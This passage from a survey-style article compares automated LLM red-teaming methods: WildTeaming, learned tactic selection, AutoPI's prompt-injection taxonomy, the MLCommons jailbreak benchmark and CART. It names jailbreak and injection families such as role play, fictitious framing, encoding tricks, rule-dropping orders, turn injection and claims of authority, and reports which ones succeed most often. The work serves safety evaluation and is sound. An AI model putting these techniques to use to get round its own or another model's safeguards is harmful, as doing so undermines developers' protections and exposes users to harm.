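WildTeaming then has a model rewrite harmful requests using randomly chosen tactics. Its successful attacks on HarmBench contained 39 to 61 clusters of tactics, depending on the target, compared with 26 to 30 for PAIR. This count is close to what WildTeaming varies by design. The average embedding similarity between successful attacks was almost the same for both methods, at about 0.53. Among only the first five successful attacks on each request, WildTeaming's were less alike, with a similarity of about 0.72, compared with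 about 0.79 for PAIR.

### Learning which tactics to combine

Choosing requests and tactics at random wastes many attempts on combinations that the target model resists. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, instead train a small neural network to choose from WildTeaming's pool of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics, which allows more than 8 trillion combinations of one request and two tactics.

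At each step, the system draws 500 combinations at random and represents each as a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. For each combination, the network estimates the expected success $\mu$ and the uncertainty $\sigma$ of that estimate. The system then draws a score

$$\hat r\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)$$

and tries the combination with the highest draw. An unfamiliar combination has a large $\sigma$, so it sometimes wins despite a modest $\mu$. After each attack, the network updates on whether it succeeded. A setting that scales $\sigma$ controls how much the system explores.

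The table shows 10,000 attempts against Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. The last three rows describe only the successful attacks.

| Measure | Random choice | Learned, more exploration | Learned, less exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |
| Different requests | 1,763 | 2,240 | 1,900 |
| Different tactics | 1,696 | 2,136 | 3,435 |
| Average similarity between requests | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.240 |

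The system tripled its success rate with less exploration but concentrated on similar requests. With more exploration, it found more successes than random choice did, and they were about as varied.

The count of different tactics can overstate their variety, because two entries in the pool may describe the same trick. Zymet and colleagues' exploring run against Llama 3 70B succeeded with 1,414 different tactics. When they clustered the run's tactics, they found nine families, such as fictitious framing, role play and obfuscation. The requests formed 14 topics. Zymet and colleagues note that these groups reflect WildTeaming's own categories. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* similarly describes the system as finding known classes of weakness more efficiently.

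Because the pool is fixed, the system could hardly have found anything but these nine families, so they are not evidence about what models can name. In the run with less exploration, every 500 successes against Mistral 7B used about 480 different tactics, so the system had little reason to prefer particular ones. Zymet and colleagues suggest that their targets guard against some kinds of request but not necessarily against kinds of tactic. If so, splitting tactics more finely would tell a developer little about what to repair.

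### Proposing the axis itself

The clearest case of a model that proposes axes comes from robotics. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux, 2026) uses GPT-4o to write the descriptors for a simulated robot arm. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as grasping a mug. The model proposes four moments in the movement at which to measure something, then four quantities to measure, listing each set of four together to avoid repeats. Pairing every moment with every quantity gives 16 descriptors.

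The search keeps a separate grid for each of the 16 descriptors, enters every candidate in all of them, and draws parents from all of them, so it does not have to choose the best descriptor. Garrabé and colleagues explain that it is easy to get a descriptor that "seems" relevant from a model, but much harder to get one that both helps the search explore and gives useful variety.

They tested the method on four tasks and sorted the successful movements into a grid using a hand-written descriptor. The table shows the average number of different grid positions these movements filled over five runs.

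| Task | Hand-written descriptor | One model-written descriptor | Sixteen model-written descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 5.8 | 140.5 | 375.5 |
| Open a drawer | 113.2 | 97.0 | 334.4 |
| Turn on a tap | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Slide a mug | 109.8 | 137.6 | 140.6 |

The sixteen descriptors did best on the first two tasks even though the scoring used the experts' own descriptor, so relabelling is unlikely to explain the result. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 181 and 154 on those tasks. The experiment had no version with several hand-written descriptors, so much of the gain may come from running many grids at once. The sixteen-descriptor search also tried three model-written fitness functions before choosing one. Garrabé and colleagues think the hand-written descriptors filled too slowly for runs of 50 generations and expect them to do better in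 longer ones.

In the mug example, the moments the model proposed were the start, the first contact between gripper and mug, the first moment when the mug left the table, and the end. The quantities were the gripper's position, its orientation, the mug's position and a record of which objects were touching. Pairing the gripper's position with first contact gives exactly the descriptor that the experts had written.

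Other pairings are of little use. The gripper is always touching the mug at first contact, and the mug's starting position is probably the same in every run. The model also chose the axes from a list of measurable quantities that the researchers supplied, so humans still decided what an axis could measure.

One part of AutoRedTeamer comes close to proposing axes. A language model breaks a broad risk such as hate speech into components, including the group under attack, coded language and discriminatory narratives, and lists settings such as social media and workplaces. Another module varies the test prompts by demographic target, technical approach and situation. A developer could turn each of these distinctions into an axis, but AutoRedTeamer uses them to write prompts and does not sort an archive by them. The developers' instructions also guide the breakdown, so it is unclear how much of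 it comes from the model.

Running several grids at once could suit attack archives, because each candidate needs only one response from the target and one harm score, however many grids there are. Each extra axis adds one more label from a scoring model. The model would have to measure these labels, because a prompt written for a cell in one grid has no known place in the others.

### Known names and new prompts

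A sceptic can argue that a language model mostly names what was in its training data, so its list will contain the families in published work on jailbreaks, perhaps in more detail. AutoDAN-Turbo's results fit this view, because new attackers produced new names but new targets never did, and the library seems to have lacked most of the seven published strategies.

The opposing view is that a category only has to guide the search, and that a model can define one without any prior list. Finer or combined categories would then direct the attacker to prompts it would otherwise have missed. The robotics results and AutoDAN-Turbo's lead over a fixed list support this view, although neither experiment isolates the effect of the categories.

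The evidence favours the sceptic on names and mildly favours the other side on search. By the relabelling criteria, most of the reported gains come from subdividing or combining known styles. The clearest extensions beyond Rainbow Teaming's list came from papers that AutoRedTeamer drew on and user prompts that WildTeaming collected, rather than from the model itself. AutoRedTeamer's logic puzzles and cultural references are the best candidates for new styles that a model proposed, but puzzles may overlap with word play, and the main results do not give separate success rates for either style.

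Training dates could help show whether a model recalled a category or discovered it. Researchers would choose a family of attacks first published after the training data of both the attacker and the naming model ended. They would use the published prompts to confirm that the target is vulnerable, then run the search with no access to papers. If the search found working attacks from that family and gave them their own entry, neither model could have recalled the family from the publication. They might still have pieced it together from older descriptions of similar tricks, so the researchers would also have to check forums and chat logs for earlier versions.

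## Reasons to keep hand-chosen categories

Testing whether a new model is safer than the last one requires categories that stay the same. The cells of a learned archive move whenever the search retrains its encoder, and a strategy library grows by different amounts with different attackers, so neither is much use for this comparison.

### Comparing models on one list

MLCommons, the consortium whose risk categories Ruby Teaming borrowed, has built a jailbreak benchmark around a fixed list. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sorts single-prompt attacks by mechanism, meaning how an attack gets round a model's safeguards. The list has four families, divided into eight categories and then 17 narrower mechanisms, called leaves. A separate list holds 11 hazards, such as violent crime and privacy violations. The mechanisms correspond to Rainbow Teaming's columns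 and the hazards to its rows.

The team chose 24 harmful requests for each hazard and sent all 264 to eight open-weight models, both as written and rewritten with jailbreaks. The resilience gap is the resulting drop in safe responses:

$$RG=NVR_{\text{baseline}}-NVR_{\text{attack}}$$

where $NVR$, the non-violating rate, is the share of responses that comply with the benchmark's written safety standard. The same requests and the same judge produce both shares. The table gives unsafe responses for some of the hazards.

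| Hazard | Plain requests | With jailbreaks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

Violent crime looked like the safest row on plain requests, with about 3 unsafe responses out of 192, but it had the largest gap. The columns can also help a developer decide what to train against first, which here might be misleading frames. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that demand the answer in a set format drew them 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding tricks, direct orders to drop the rules and two kinds of altered wording were all between 12.0% and 14.9%. Maple and colleagues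 caution that a model may answer an encoded request harmlessly just because it cannot decode it, so a low rate in that column may not mean that the safeguards worked.

The list also lets readers count the gaps in the benchmark. The team implemented 12 attacks, at least one per category, and assigned each attack to a single leaf, so at least 5 of the 17 leaves had no attack. They dropped the results for one category, content framing and deception, because of a limitation in the automated judge.

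Keeping the same categories does not by itself make scores comparable. The gap fell from 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark to 7.57, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. The judge is also unreliable. Against human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, but it flagged only 18.65% under attack. Its error rates on the benchmark's responses must therefore be different, and the paper does not give them.

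The team withholds each model's per-hazard results until it can report margins of error. With 24 requests per hazard, one response moves a model's baseline by about four percentage points.

### What a list without overlaps buys

Rainbow Teaming's styles overlap, so one weakness can look like two. *AutoPI* tries to avoid this in its prompt-injection tests with a taxonomy called PIAtlas, which classifies injections only by how the attacker constructs the text, not by where the text appears or what the attacker wants. Its six classes, which include social engineering, obfuscation and scenario framing, contain 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

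The paper sets three conditions for a list of categories that guides a search. The categories must not overlap, so that it is clear which one produced each successful attack. They must all divide attacks by the same feature, or coverage of techniques gets mixed up with coverage of goals. Each category must be concrete enough for a language model to write an attack from its description.

For each test scenario, the system first tries one existing injection. If that fails, a model writes one for each of the 132 sub-techniques, and the system reworks each of these that fails up to three times. The search stops at the first success or after 529 attempts. An alternative setting skips the sub-techniques and keeps reworking the existing injection. The table compares both settings with two attackers that prepare in advance. PIMiner builds a library of strategies, and Climbing the Hill trains an attacker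 by reinforcement learning. The target is Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, on the AgentDojo benchmark.

| Attacker | Techniques with a success, of 34 | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoPI*, working through the list | 31 | 42.9% |
| *AutoPI*, reworking one injection | 20 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 84.1% |

The success rates come from runs with roughly equal compute for each attacker, while the technique counts come from longer runs for the two rivals. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the search through the list, but over 99% of its successes contained a claim of authority. A developer who saw only its success rate would learn that the model is weak, but little about its other weaknesses.

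To reduce the usual advantage of scoring a method on its own axis, the developers had another model label every successful injection from its text alone. When they compared 98 successes from each method, the search through the list led PIMiner by 2.5 techniques (22.9 against 20.4), down from nine. On embedding distance, which uses no taxonomy, PIMiner tied by one model's measure and led by another's. When they left out the scenarios that the existing injection already broke, the search through the list led on both. It probably does cover more techniques than PIMiner, but by less than the headline count suggests.

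Even when categories don't overlap, an attack can belong to several of them. According to *AutoPI*, the median injection template in curated collections uses three techniques from two classes. Maple and colleagues count only the dominant mechanism of each attack. The injection labels allow several techniques per attack. When there are few successes to count, this favours attackers that combine techniques.

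The strongest evidence for restricting a search to named categories comes from a Google DeepMind test that *AutoPI* cites. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to turn injection, which imitates the structure of a conversation. The unrestricted attacker evidently had not made full use of turn injection.

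Breadth may also matter when attacks are used to train a model to resist them. In another study cited there, a team expanded a model's safety training with attacks that clustered on two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. *AutoPI* does not train a model on its own, more varied attacks, so it is still unknown whether covering the list produces a better defence.

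### Harms that a search might neglect

Some harms need testing because a law or a company's policy forbids them, even if a search would find easier targets elsewhere. Maple and colleagues argue that a benchmark meant for purchasing, release decisions or reports to regulators must state why each hazard is included or excluded. They leave out specialised advice, for example, because their standard requires only a disclaimer for it, and someone using a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers.

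An adaptive search spends its budget where it finds failures. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe a search over a grid of 12 risks by 9 capabilities, the abilities that a test exercises, such as reasoning or the safe use of tools. Each test has one main cell, with optional tags for others. The search tries every risk once and then mostly follows the weaknesses it finds. For a risk $r$ with $n_r$ tests and $f_r$ failures, it draws a random number

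$$\theta_r\sim\text{Beta}(f_r+1,\;n_r-f_r+1)$$

and tests the risk with the highest draw. A risk with 5 failures in 10 tests draws 0.5 on average. One with no failures in a single test draws a third on average, but the draws vary widely, so it still gets a turn now and then.

In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered one risk each and found no failures. The first failure appeared on test 13. Of the remaining 87 tests, 58 went to the two weakest risks and 29 to the other ten, or about three each. The fixed list guaranteed that every risk was tested, but those ten risks got only about four tests each in total. If a model fails 10% of the time on a risk, four tests will find no failure in about 66% of runs ($0.9^4$). For a harm that the law forbids, a developer needs a minimum number of tests as well as a row in the grid.

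The grid also exposed gaps in existing tests. Zhang and colleagues replayed three public benchmarks and sorted the results by capability, and only three of the nine capabilities had results for all seven models. But they give no counts for individual cells, so readers cannot check how evenly the search itself covered the grid.

Adaptive testing found more failures than replaying the stored prompts for every model with a baseline, but its failure rates are hard to compare. In one experiment, seven models took turns writing tests for Kimi K2.6 and judging its responses. The failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, depending on the pairing of test writer and judge. Replaying fixed prompts gave rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the judge. Zhang and colleagues say that their rates describe what a search found, not how often the model fails in use. Replay is much better suited to tracking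 a model over time.

### When the list limits the work

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Some of them described lists that had narrowed the job. One worked on a social media platform's system for writing comments. Each member of his team of four monitored an assigned set of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond those words. Another, an outside expert, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and had to write prompts to see whether a government chatbot repeated any of them.

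Ren and colleagues warn that such checks encourage tunnel vision, because testers look only for harms that regulators or managers have already recognised. An engineer at an online retailer said that her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, which was enough to escape regulators' attention. A required list can become a similar target, and a developer who meets it has little reason to look further.

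Published lists can also create false confidence. The outside expert recalled a manager who told testers to use their imagination, guessing that engineers would already have fixed any strategy documented online. Ren and colleagues note that managers steered testers away from established strategies even when these might still have worked. Running a fixed set of old attacks on every new model would test the manager's guess.

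Knowing which category failed helps only if the organisation is willing to act. Eleven interviewees said that red-teaming began after the software was built. One tester found that his team could shut off the sensors behind a weather-forecasting system, which was a flaw in its basic design. His managers ordered the attacks to stop.

The interviewees were a small group in one country, and more than half had under a year of experience. Their accounts show that lists can narrow the work, but not how often, and the study did not compare these testers with teams that worked without lists. A category such as fraud is also much broader than a list of banned words, so it leaves a tester room to invent.

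### A fixed core with an open part

A team could combine a fixed list with an open search by keeping a core of categories and tests for comparison, searching freely alongside it, and setting a rule for when to add a category for an unclassified attack. The documentation for the three systems describes parts of this design.

| System | What stays fixed | What can change | How a new category gets in |
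|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues | Mechanisms, hazards, requests and attacks within a release | Attacks and coverage, between releases | A revision of the taxonomy |
| PIAtlas search, *AutoPI* | Sub-techniques within a run | The taxonomy file, between runs | Someone edits the file |
| CART, Zhang and colleagues | 12 risks, 9 capabilities and 4,090 stored cases | Prompts, after every result | No rule described |

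CART comes closest to a mixed design. It replays stored cases unchanged for comparison, uses the same cases as starting points for new tests, and records where each test came from. In one run of 41 tests, 4 were based on stored cases and the model wrote the other 37 without one. A prompt labeled "self-generated" may still repeat a familiar attack, because the label describes only the prompt's origin. CART also assigns every new prompt to one of the existing risks, so the search can vary the wording of prompts but cannot add categories.

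The MLCommons benchmark reports on a set of mechanisms called Tier 1 and keeps two further tiers for research and later expansion. It draws all its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so it includes only attacks that somebody already knows. The growing strategy libraries described earlier have rules for admitting new entries, but no fixed set of cells for comparison.

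Hand-chosen categories also need a pool for working attacks that fit none of them, and a rule for turning groups of those attacks into new categories. None of the three papers documents such a procedure, so the one described here is only a proposal. Raters who do not know how the search produced each attack would look for groups in the pool. Each group would have to pass the same two checks as any new label, rater agreement and a repair test. The repair test would try fresh prompts from the group on a copy of the target trained on the existing categories. If the prompts still worked, the group would get its own category in the next release. If not, training on the existing categories had already fixed the weakness, and the group could stay as a note under one of them.

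New categories can lower coverage even when the model stays the same, as splitting the role-play column did in the first example grid. Publishing coverage on both the old and new lists for one release would let readers compare results from before and after the change, if the requests and the judge also stayed the same.

The core also needs protection from developers who train on it. Maple and colleagues publish their taxonomy but keep the attack prompts private so that nobody can tune a model to those exact prompts. The 264 underlying requests come from a public practice set, but Maple and colleagues plan to switch to a private one.

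The core of hand-chosen categories takes tests away from the open search. If a team gave each of CART's 12 risks 30 tests out of a budget of 1,000, the core would use 360 and leave 640 for the search. If the model failed 10% of the time on a risk, 30 tests would miss the problem in only about 4% of runs, compared with 66% for four tests.
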